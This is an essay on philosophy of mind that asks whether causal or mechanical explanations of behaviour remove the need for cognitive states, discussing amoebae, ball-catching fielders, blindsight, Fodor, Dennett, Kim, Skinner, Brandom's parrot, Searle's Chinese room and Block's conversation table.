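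In single cells, even a specific common cause can be purely chemical. In *E. coli*, several kinds of receptor affect the motors through CheY, a protein that, when it carries a phosphate, makes the cell tumble. Biologists believe in this inner cause because they have isolated the protein, and they can explain how it works without saying that it represents food. Suppose that an amoeba had one inner quantity that rose when it lacked any of several nutrients, and that made it crawl faster, change direction less often and stop dividing. Akaike's criterion might well favour a model that included this quantity. One biologist could call it hunger and another the concentration of some molecule, but their models would have the same parameters and predictions, and so the same score. To decide whether the quantity was a cognitive state, they would need a criterion of cognition, such as whether explaining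 the amoeba's behaviour required saying that the state could be wrong.

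## Does the same reasoning remove minds from human beings?

People who doubt that an amoeba has cognitive states rarely doubt that human beings have them, so human beings are a good test of the argument. If the argument against cognition in the amoeba also rules out human beliefs, something is wrong with it. The argument does succeed for some human behaviour, and two well-studied examples show how far it applies.

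### Catching a ball

A ball hit high towards a fielder stays in the air for about three seconds. To calculate where it will land, she would need its speed, its angle and the effect of the air on it, and she can judge these only roughly. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, found that fielders follow a simpler rule. The fielder runs at whatever speed keeps the tangent of her angle of gaze (the angle above the horizontal at which she looks up at the ball) rising at a constant rate. The angle itself rises more and more slowly, so she keeps the ball only roughly steady in her field of view.

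The tangent is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her, so

distance = height / tan(angle of gaze).

Suppose the tangent rises by 0.4 every second. After two seconds it is 0.8, and if the ball is then 12 metres above her eyes, it is 15 metres away. After three seconds the tangent is 1.2, and a ball 2.4 metres up is 2 metres away. When the height reaches zero, the distance must also be zero, because the tangent is still positive. Following the rule therefore brings her to the ball without requiring her to know where or when they will meet. If she is running forward, she speeds up when the tangent rises more slowly and slows down when it rises faster. If she is running backward, she does the opposite.

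McLeod and Dienes used a bowling machine to fire about 50 balls at each of six skilled players from 45 metres away. The balls landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind the player. In a sample of 42 successful catches, only three departed reliably from the rule, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers then fired balls more steeply at one player, so that they took about four seconds instead of three to come down in a similar place. If he had known where they would land, he could have run there and waited. Instead he ran more slowly and arrived at the same moment as the ball. McLeod and Dienes add that they did not directly test what he knew, so he may have known the landing place without using it.

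The explanation is incomplete. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, say that nobody yet knows why people choose their particular path from the many available. But the explanation is still a good example of what the argument needs. A fielder can catch the ball through a simpler process than forming a belief about where it will land, and experiments indicate that players actually use this process, so we don't have to rely on parsimony.

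The rule makes only that one belief unnecessary. The player still has to see the ball, and the rule does not explain why he runs for it rather than leaving it to a teammate. Whether tracking the angle is itself cognitive depends on the criterion. It may not be cognitive by Burge's criterion, since a player can use the angle without estimating the ball's size or distance.

### Seeing without knowing it

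Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. The first patient studied extensively, known as DB, lost the left half of his visual field in 1973, when surgeons removed a malformation from the right side of his brain.

Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, showed DB a faint striped patch about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. The patch appeared in one of two periods, and he had to choose which, guessing if necessary. He then pressed a key to report whether he had been aware of anything. In 50 trials on his blind side, he chose correctly 84% of the time and reported no awareness. The chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in a million. In 50 trials on his sighted side, randomly mixed with these,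 he was right 56% of the time, close to chance. Six people of about his age with normal sight averaged 57%.

In an earlier set of 30 trials on the blind side alone, DB was right in 87% of trials but reported awareness in 80%. He said it felt as if a finger were pointing through the screen. When the researchers mixed trials from the two sides, his reports of awareness disappeared and his accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that his accuracy did not depend on whatever had led him to report awareness.

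If DB's reports are correct, they show that he can do this task without awareness, but not that he can do it without cognition. *Unconscious knowledge* treats correct guesses like his as a sign that the patient has processed the stimulus cognitively. Burge also counts blindsight as perception. In Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, the philosopher Ian Phillips uses Burge's criterion of perceptual constancy against him, arguing that the evidence so far suggests these patients lack it. DB, for instance, matched coloured stimuli purely by the wavelength of the light, whereas a person with normal sight can see a surface as the same colour when the lighting changes. If Phillips is right, DB registers light on his blind side but perceives nothing there.

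Phillips also doubts that awareness is missing, and argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that patients have conscious experiences too poor for them to report as seeing. Suppose the strength of DB's experience was 3 in the first period and 1 in the second. If he reports awareness only when the strength is above 5, he will correctly choose the first period and deny being aware of anything in either. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found signs of such degraded vision in a patient, GR. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients can rate their experience on a four-point scale instead of answering yes or no.

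Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply with an experiment on another patient, GY. The experimenters used weaker stimuli on his good side so he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides, so he was not simply more cautious about the blind one. Phillips suggests that GY may have applied a stricter standard on that side because the experiences seemed less visual to him. Whoever is right about awareness, these patients understand the instructions and press the buttons deliberately, so blindsight is no evidence that a person can function without a mind.

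### Does the argument prove too much?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes a story of Fodor's as an example of how well we predict one another from beliefs and desires. A stranger phoned him in New York from Arizona to ask whether he would like to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor said yes and promised to be on the 3 p.m. flight. When he got off the plane days later, his host was there to meet him.

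Most philosophers of mind now think that every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause. If so, sound from the telephone moved Fodor's eardrum, nerve cells fired, and a long chain of other physical events took him to the airport. If a chemical explanation of the amoeba's crawling makes a cognitive state unnecessary, a physical explanation of Fodor's journey should make his belief about Tuesday unnecessary too. The same reasoning would apply to every belief anyone has ever had. Philosophers say such an argument proves too much, because it leads just as easily to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts.

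The physical process in Fodor's brain may itself involve a belief, as with the woman who took her umbrella. But a similar point supports attributing mental states to the amoeba as much as to Fodor.

Some philosophers, called eliminativists, accept that people have no beliefs. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that we use a theory, folk psychology, when we talk about beliefs and desires, and that it is a poor one. He said it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it. People often object that Churchland must believe eliminativism in order to assert it. He replied that this assumes the theory in dispute, as if someone argued that a person who denies vital spirits must be dead.

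Churchland's argument depends on folk psychology being a bad theory rather than an unnecessary one. The history of heat shows why the difference matters. Once physicists could explain heat by the motion of molecules, they could predict how two molecules would collide without mentioning temperature or caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. They gave up caloric because it had led to false predictions. In the 1790s, for example, Count Rumford found that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as he kept boring, although a cannon should contain only a limited amount of the fluid. But physicists kept temperature because its laws held and they could say what molecules are doing when something is hot.

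An eliminativist therefore has to show that beliefs are like caloric. Fodor's flight example suggests that they are more like temperature, since a theory can fail to explain sleep and still predict travel plans correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor did not insist on the word "belief", which he thought might be too vague for science. He argued that a mature psychology would include states that are about things and that cause behaviour. Neuroscience could therefore force us to give up much of folk psychology without showing that people lack cognitive states.

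### What a Martian would miss

Dennett answered the objection in 1981 by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the physics of our bodies, without thinking of us as having beliefs. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he phoned in an order for shares. But they might not notice that he could have placed the order with different movements, or that somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Dennett said they would have missed a real pattern in the world.

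In a later paper he explained that a pattern is real, roughly, if we can use it to describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. Suppose a row of 1,000 squares alternates between black and white except for ten mistakes. Listing the colours one by one takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers. We could instead state the rule and say where the mistakes are. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any one position, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the ten mistakes take 100 answers. Someone who had memorised the whole list without noticing the alternation would have missed a fact about the row, even though the pattern has exceptions.

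Fodor's journey fits a pattern of this kind. If his host had written a letter instead of phoning, Fodor would still have come on Tuesday. If the host had said "Wednesday" on the phone, Fodor would have come a day later. Physically, the two phone calls are very similar, while the call and the letter have little in common. We can predict which changes will affect his journey by considering what Fodor comes to believe.

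This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs have nothing left to explain once physics has explained each movement. It does less to show that beliefs are inner causes, because very different inner workings might produce the same pattern of behaviour. Fodor wanted to show that beliefs are inner causes, and criticised Dennett for treating them as useful instruments of prediction.

Dennett's reply also doesn't draw a sharp line between people and simpler things. Attributing beliefs becomes useful when no short rule linking stimuli to movements can account for the behaviour, and in this respect an amoeba differs from a person by degree.

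### Do beliefs have anything left to cause?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different worry, known as the exclusion argument, against non-reductive physicalists. They hold that every mental state depends on a physical state, but that kinds of mental state are not identical with kinds of physical state. Their main reason is that different physical states can realise the same belief in different people, or in the same person at different times. Applied to Fodor's case, Kim's argument goes as follows.

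- Fodor's belief about Tuesday depends on a state of his brain but is not identical with it.
- The state of his brain is sufficient to cause his journey.
- An effect does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at the same moment.
- So the brain state causes the journey and the belief causes nothing.

Kim thought philosophers should give up the first premise rather than conclude that people have no beliefs. If having the belief just is being in a brain state that plays a certain role, there is only one cause, so there is no competition.

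Non-reductive physicalists usually reply that the belief and the brain state are not separate in the way the two gunmen are. In Stephen Yablo's well-known 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but its being red is not a rival cause, because being scarlet is a way of being red. If anything, red is the better explanation, since she would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, Fodor's brain state is one way of having the belief, and he would still have gone to Arizona if his nerve cells had realised the belief slightly differently.

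A defender of Kim can answer that this shows which property to mention in an explanation, but not which property is the cause. However, if a sufficient cause at a lower level meant that nothing at a higher level could cause anything, beliefs would not be the only things to lose their causal role. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, points out that genes consist of elementary particles but have their effects because of how those particles are organised. The same is true of the molecules that move an amoeba, so anyone who used exclusion to rule out the amoeba's cognitive states would risk ruling out its chemistry as well.

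Kim replied to this kind of objection that wholes can have powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can, so the table does not compete with them as a cause. This reply preserves the causal role of chemistry, but it equally preserves the causal role of beliefs if they consist in how a brain is organised, a view close to the reduction that Kim recommended. The conclusion that beliefs cause nothing requires both that beliefs are distinct from brain states and that the two compete as causes. We have good reason to reject at least one of these claims. If we do, a complete physical explanation of a creature's behaviour is compatible with its having cognitive states that also cause that behaviour.

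### What introspection and speech add

Perhaps all this is unnecessary, because we can each tell directly that we have beliefs. We do not posit our own thoughts to explain our movements, so an argument about what to posit may seem irrelevant to those thoughts.

However, introspection is a poor guide to how we do things. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they knew which way to run for a catch. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and his theory of how people use it was wrong. In another experiment, nine people paid attention to the angle while catching balls and then chose from seven descriptions of how it had changed. For the ball that each person caught closest to eye level, only one chose the right description.

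These mistakes concern how people catch balls. They give us no reason to think the players were wrong about wanting to catch a ball or seeing one. Introspection is therefore some evidence that we have such states, even though it reveals little about how they work. An eliminativist would reply that we use the vocabulary of folk psychology to describe what we find in ourselves, so introspection cannot independently vindicate folk psychology. Each person can also introspect on only their own mind, so we need other people's reports to extend the evidence to them.

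Speech also lets researchers discover differences they would otherwise miss. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes a rhesus monkey called Helen, whose primary visual cortex Lawrence Weiskrantz removed in the 1960s. At first she seemed completely blind, but seven years after someone began to play with her and coax her to use her eyes, she could run round a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts. She couldn't say whether she was aware of seeing them. If DB had been unable to report his experience, researchers would probably have concluded that he could see on his left side.

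But speaking is a bodily act, and what people say depends systematically on their circumstances. The argument therefore applies to speech too, unless speech has some feature that simple causal processes cannot explain.

### Is speech a conditioned response?

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech this way in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He had taught rats to press levers by rewarding them with food, and he called a consequence that makes behaviour more likely "reinforcement". On his view, a thirsty child who says "water" and gets some becomes more likely to say it when she is next thirsty. Similarly, adults approve when a child says "dog" when a dog is there, and the presence of dogs comes to control her use of the word. Skinner thought a child's history of reinforcement and her present circumstances would be enough to explain what she says, so he did not mention what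 she believes or means.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and argued that this was an explanation in name only. One of Skinner's examples was a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly under the control of some subtle property of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person could also have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, that it was hanging too low, or that he had never seen it before. Skinner could say that a different property controlled each remark. But we could identify the property only after hearing the remark, so we could never use it to predict the remark.

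In the laboratory, stimulus control means something more definite. An experimenter can turn on a light and predict that the rat will press the lever. Pfungst could control Clever Hans's tapping in this way. Chomsky complained that Skinner relied on the authority of such experiments in cases where nobody had identified the stimulus. He objected to Skinner's use of "reinforcement" for the same reason. Skinner thought a writer could be reinforced by the prospect of readers she will never meet, which is very different from reinforcing a rat with a pellet.

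Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner in 1970. He said that Skinner had hypothesised that principles established in the laboratory would also apply to speech, and had never claimed to know every cause of every remark. Several causes can also act together, so one painting may prompt different remarks on different days. This is a fair defence of Skinner's research programme. But establishing step 2 for speech requires identifying a process without cognition that is enough to produce speech, and hypothesising that such a process exists does not identify one. Chomsky's review showed that Skinner had not yet explained speech without appealing to beliefs, though it did not prove that speakers have them.

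### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

The systematicity of thought gives a more positive reason to think that people have inner representations. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this needs an explanation, and that the best one is that thoughts have parts. If a thinker has separate representations of John, Mary and loving, and a way of combining them, she can put them in either order. With ten names and five verbs she can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts, including ones like "John loves John", from only 15 parts. If she had instead learned 500 unconnected responses, as a tourist might memorise sentences from a phrase book, she could easily have learned one of a pair without the other.

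Fodor also used structured representations to explain reasoning. Someone who believes that if John ran then Mary swam, and who learns that John ran, can conclude that Mary swam. The mathematician Alan Turing's work had shown that a machine can draw the same conclusion by responding only to the shapes and arrangement of symbols. Each step has an ordinary physical cause, yet true beliefs reliably lead to true conclusions. Fodor thought this explained how thinking could be both mechanical and rational, so he did not see the discovery of a mechanism as a reason to doubt that people have minds.

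Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple connected units. They said that because one could build a network that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", networks do not explain why human thought is systematic. At best, they said, a network might be the hardware that runs a system of structured symbols.

Connectionists responded by designing networks that handle structure in other ways. Calvo and colleagues mention early proposals by Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and Timothy van Gelder. In a simple version of Smolensky's proposal, John has the code (1, 1), Mary (1, −1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put a person in a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's code by each number in the role's code, which gives four products. It then adds the results for the two people.

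| Thought | John in his role | Mary in her role | Sum, stored across four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| Mary loves John | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

No unit in the network stands for John. But adding the first two units together, and then the last two, gives (2, 2) for the first thought and (2, −2) for the second. These are twice John's code and twice Mary's, so the network can recover who does the loving.

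Fodor's side answered that such a network can be systematic but does not have to be, because a designer has to choose the codes and the multiplication. As Calvo and colleagues put it, Fodor's side wanted an explanation of systematicity rather than a simulation of it. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later pointed out that a system of structured symbols does not guarantee systematicity either, because it can contain a rule that allows John only in the first position.

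The two sides disagree about the form of the brain's representations, but both say that it has them. In Smolensky's network, four units together carry information about who loves whom, and a list of stimuli and responses could not explain what the network does with this information. Systematicity is therefore evidence against Skinner's approach whether or not Fodor was right about symbols.

Systematicity is not evidence that only human beings have representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals without language probably have systematic minds too. Calvo and colleagues cite Robert Cummins's observation that visual perception has systematic features that do not depend on language. Someone who can see a cup to the left of a plate can also see a plate to the left of a cup. Desert ants seem to have a modest version of the same ability, because an ant that can store a vector of 3 metres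 east and 4 north can presumably store one of 4 metres east and 3 north. This is much simpler than thinking that Mary loves John, but a separate learned response for each place would not explain it.

### Which step has to change?

If we are to keep attributing cognitive states to people, we have to restrict step 3, the rule against positing states we do not need. In the argument, a state is unneeded if something else is enough to produce the response, so we do not need Fodor's belief about Tuesday. Under a better rule, we would leave out a state only if we lost no explanation or prediction across everything the creature does. Without Fodor's belief, we can no longer explain why a letter and a phone call would have had the same effect.

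One could keep step 3 but reject step 2 for human beings, by arguing that the processes in their brains involve beliefs. That may well be true, but we would then have to know that people have beliefs before we could apply the argument to them, so the argument could not help us find out whether any other creature has them.

Under the restricted rule, we can still explain how the fielder runs without mentioning his belief about where the ball will land, because the rule about his angle of gaze predicts his running better.

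We also have to apply the same standard to other animals. If we keep Fodor's belief because it explains what many of his actions have in common, we cannot dismiss a bee's map because some other mechanism could produce each of her flights. The desert ant's home vector does well by this standard because it helps to explain both the ant's successes and its errors. For the amoeba, a short rule about chemicals accounts for nearly everything biologists have seen it do, so at present we lose little or nothing by leaving cognitive states out. That could change if the conditioning experiments hold up and researchers find that amoebae use what they have learned in several different ways.

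An exception for creatures that can speak, which Descartes made and some people would prefer, does not cover all human beings. A ten-month-old baby who pulls away a cloth to get the toy underneath cannot yet tell us what she believes, and neither can some people who have lost their speech after a stroke. We credit them with beliefs partly because of what they do, and chimpanzees can give us evidence of that kind too.

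## Why does the right response not settle whether the responder understands?

A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot became as reliable as a person with good eyesight, the two would make the same sounds in response to the same things. Most people would still say that only the person knew what she was saying. It is harder to say what the parrot lacks, since it responds as reliably as she does.

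### What the parrot does not know

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, takes his answer from Wilfrid Sellars. The person and the parrot share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning reliable causal sensitivity. A piece of iron has one too, because it rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones. Brandom accepts that nobody could learn anything by observation without such dispositions. But having one is not enough for knowledge, since the iron does not know when it is wet.

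On this account, the person also knows what follows from her claim and what would count against it. If a tomato is red, she can conclude that it is coloured. If somebody tells her it is scarlet, she can conclude that it is red. If she finds it is green all over, she has to take back her claim that it is red. The parrot does none of this. We can still learn from a reliable parrot that something red is nearby, just as we can from a photocell, but we do the reasoning ourselves.

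Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, puts a human being in the parrot's position. Somebody hands you a wand whose handle lights up whenever you point it at something "grivey". You find that doorknobs and cats are grivey, and that microphones and dogs are not. You could label things correctly for years and still have no idea what you were finding out about them. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic would be equally uninformative until the owner explained that red meant "throw away", green meant "keep" and yellow meant "look through first", because only then would you know what followed from each sticker.

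Brandom adds that having to learn a label does not make it a description. By this standard, even a perfectly controlled experiment showing that an amoeba can be conditioned would not show that it understood anything. He also argues in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that nobody can have only one concept, since grasping "red" involves knowing how it bears on others such as "coloured" and "green".

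He concludes that the parrot lacks conceptual understanding because its response has no inferential role, meaning no place in a network of reasons. He does not deny that the parrot sees the tomato.

One objection is that this standard seems to deny understanding to animals and infants, who cannot give reasons. Brandom allows people to call mere labels concepts if they want to avoid being "beastly to the beasts", as long as they don't then credit the animal with everything that goes with describing. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves open whether animals and infants have anything more than labels.

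Suppose a child too young to talk sees someone hide a toy under one of two cups. She lifts one cup, finds nothing, and goes straight to the other. If controls ruled out that she was just trying each cup in turn, she would seem to have treated the empty cup as a reason to look under the other one. Brandom's own examples make her case hard to dismiss. He counts practical consequences, such as throwing a box away, among the consequences that turn a label into a description, and he describes concluding that a red raspberry is ripe and eating it. But he also attributes to Sellars the view that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word. If practical inference is enough for understanding, we can test which infants and animals are capable of it. If understanding also requires words, Brandom needs an argument that the child is not reasoning.

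### The Chinese room

One more question would show that the parrot does not understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) describes a case in which further questions would not help. He was writing about a computer program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people would say no, although this is not stated in the story. Schank's program could give answers like this because its programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants. It therefore did some of what the parrot could not, and its defenders claimed that it literally understood the stories.

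Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and specify which symbols he should pass out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions about them, or that he is passing out answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. When he receives stories and questions in English, his answers are just as good, and he understands the stories and questions.

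Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. A program manipulates symbols by their shape, so someone can follow it perfectly without knowing what any symbol means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the larger target is functionalism, especially the version that treats minds as information-processing systems. Searle accepts that some machines can think, since he says human beings are machines that think.

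The room also raises a difficulty for Brandom. If somebody asks in Chinese whether red things are coloured, the rulebook will produce "yes". If understanding "red" is just the practical ability to answer such questions correctly, then something in the room has that ability, though Searle still doesn't know which symbol means red. Brandom could reply that making a claim also means committing oneself to it, and Searle commits himself to nothing by passing out a shape. That seems right about Searle, but it leaves open whether anything else in the room could make a commitment.

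Defenders of the systems reply say we should ask whether the whole system understands, including the rulebook and the notes as well as the man. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He concludes that the system would not understand it either.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a person can contain a process that does something he knows nothing about. The fielders described earlier used the angle of their gaze to catch balls but could not explain how they caught them. If we asked the man about the Chinese story in English, he would say he had no idea what it was about, but if we asked in Chinese, the reply would describe a burned hamburger. His ignorance is good evidence about the part of him that answers in English, but it doesn't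 settle whether the process that answers in Chinese understands the story.

Searle replies that the Chinese process "knows" only that one squiggle follows another. He says the only reason to credit it with more is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers show understanding is the point in dispute. He is right that the systems reply doesn't establish that the room understands. But to conclude from his example that the room doesn't understand, we must already accept that nothing could understand by following rules about shapes.

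Searle also objects that if the room understood, so would his stomach, because we could describe digestion as information processing. But to read answers about restaurants from a stomach's movements, we would have to invent a new interpretation for every question and already know the answer. The room's rulebook fixes its answers in advance, so the comparison fails.

### Would a body help?

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot that has a camera and limbs, so that its symbol for hamburgers is connected to hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this idea to causal theories of reference, on which a word stands for a thing partly because of causal connections between them. Searle says the reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives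 come from the camera, and some he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

The man learns nothing because he never sees the pictures. A defender of the robot reply would say that the robot sees the hamburger and that the man is only a component, as ignorant of it as one of our nerve cells would be. The robot reply therefore depends on the systems reply, but improves on it by connecting the system to the things its symbols are supposed to mean.

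Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, argue that cameras and limbs only make the rulebook longer. In their example, someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" The rules relate symbols to other symbols, so the answer does not depend on whether Searle has eaten, and he could converse fluently about food while starving. Nasuto and Bishop conclude that meaning requires a connection to the system's own bodily states as well as to outside objects.

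This is a good objection to a robot that has nothing at stake. But an engineer could connect the robot's word "hungry" to its battery charge, so that it said it was hungry and looked for a socket when it needed power. Nasuto and Bishop would regard the battery gauge as one more sensor to correlate with the others, and they think meaning depends on the biology of a living body. But hunger also reaches a brain as signals, so they still have to explain why those signals have meaning and the robot's do not.

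### A table of every conversation

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we ask whether a machine can pass a test instead of whether it can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, points out that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist mainly by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. To avoid relying on judges, Block considers a better definition of conversational intelligence: the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

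Block then describes a machine that would have this capacity without being intelligent. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

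Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white in one game and black in the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly in both without needing to know any strategy. But Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent without the borrowing, even if its table had come into existence by cosmic accident and had no programmers, because looking up a line is such an elementary process.

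He is therefore objecting only to a particular kind of internal processing. He says it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He also disagrees with Searle about programs, saying in a footnote that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that others lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states.

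### Could anyone build the table?

The natural reply is that no such table could exist. With 26 letters and a space there are 27 symbols, so the number of possible strings of 100 characters is

27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, we would need about 10⁶³ universes to store them all.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so a table restricted to English would be much smaller. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) assumes that each character of English carries only about one bit of information, or one yes-or-no choice. On that assumption, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, English strings of 100 characters. A string of that length is only about 20 words, or six seconds of speech, and every further six seconds multiplies the number of strings by 10³⁰.

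Shieber works out how long a conversation such a machine could keep up if it used the whole universe as its memory, with one bit in every Planck volume, a volume far smaller than any particle. The limit is

longest conversation = log₂(bits of storage) / (bits of conversation per second).

The universe would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, whose base-2 logarithm is about 610. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 16.7 bits a second, so the machine would run out of replies in less than 37 seconds. In a universe ten times as wide, it would last only 0.6 seconds longer. Allowing time for signals to cross the memory at the speed of light reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

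Block had anticipated the objection and made his own rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents claimed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and if something could have that capacity without being intelligent, the two are not the same.

This is a good defence of his conclusion about the definition. But a judge who has talked to a real machine for an hour wants to know whether it is looking up its replies, and Shieber's calculation shows that it can't be doing so in Block's way. In earlier work, Shieber proposed adding to the definition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that anyone who amends the definition in this way concedes his point, because the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside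 the machine. He is right, but a long enough conversation can test that condition. The calculation doesn't rule out another of Block's suggestions, a much smaller table combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, which might do as well as most people in a long and boring test.

### Does a causal explanation show that understanding is absent?

None of these philosophers objects to the parrot, the room or the table on the ground that its responses are caused. For Brandom, causal dispositions are a necessary part of observation. Block compares one causal process with another. Searle thinks that a person understands English because she is the kind of organism whose physical structure can cause understanding. He rejects functionalism, so one doesn't have to be a functionalist to accept that people can understand what they say even if it has a complete causal explanation.

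Yet Searle comes close to the argument about the amoeba when he discusses a robot that behaves exactly like a human. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he says the hypothesis that it had one would be "unwarranted and unnecessary" if we discovered that a man inside was producing its behaviour by matching symbols to rules.

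Taken alone, this reasoning would make Searle's own mind unnecessary too, just as it would Fodor's belief about Tuesday. Searle would not accept that, because he believes the processes in his brain produce understanding. His case against the robot therefore depends on the explanation of its behaviour being a program, since he thinks programs can't produce understanding. Someone who rejects that claim could accept the same explanation and say it describes how the robot understands.

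Understanding might consist in causal processes of the right kind, as temperature turned out to consist in the motion of molecules. An account of those processes would then be an account of understanding, even if it never mentioned understanding.

Brandom thinks that claiming something involves commitments, which a physical description leaves out, so he would not expect the word "understands" to appear in one. The commitments may exist all the same. A chemist could describe all the ink on a mortgage without mentioning a debt, and the borrower would still owe the money.

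A causal account can count against understanding, though. If we opened a machine and found Block's table, we would have an excellent reason to deny that it understood us. That reason would depend on the kind of process we found, so we would need some idea of which kinds are good enough. Searle and Block disagree about this. Searle imagines a man turning valves in a system of water pipes that has one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thinks the pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce understanding. By the test in Block's footnote, the pipes might well qualify if the causal relations among their states mirrored those in the speaker.

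### What would count as evidence?

Even if no response is proof of understanding, some patterns of response are much more likely with understanding than without it.

One is success in new cases, since a system that has only memorised its responses will fail on anything not on its list. Shieber shows how a modest sample can support a conclusion about a huge range of cases. Suppose a system would respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible questions. If we ask it 100 of these questions, chosen at random, the chance that it answers more than three quarters of them sensibly is less than about 1 in 500. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for such a score, provided the sample is random and the system has not met the questions before.

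But the parrot also succeeds in one kind of new case, because it says "That's red" about red things it has never seen. To find out whether it has more than a label, we have to change the task as well as the object. Someone who understands the stickers in the attic will throw away a suitcase with a red sticker, even if she has only seen stickers on boxes. She will also object if her brother puts a red sticker on the family photographs. She has never practised either response, but both follow from what red stickers mean.

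Inference is especially important on Brandom's account, and a tester can look for it by giving a system two pieces of information separately and seeing whether it uses them together. A person who is told on Monday that red stickers mean "throw away" and on Tuesday that the blue suitcase has a red sticker can work out that the suitcase will be thrown away. With creatures that can't talk, the tester has to look for such combinations in what they do, as with the child and the cups. A single success could still be a trained response, so the evidence is stronger if the same piece of information affects how the system does several different tasks.

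Correcting errors is also good evidence of understanding, but only if the system uses what it knows to find the error. Brandom retells Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop. After the shop installs electric lights, John finds that ties he calls green often turn out to be blue when he takes them outside. He knows that taking a tie outside doesn't change its colour, and other people agree with what he sees in daylight. So he stops saying that a tie under the lights is green and learns to say that it looks green.

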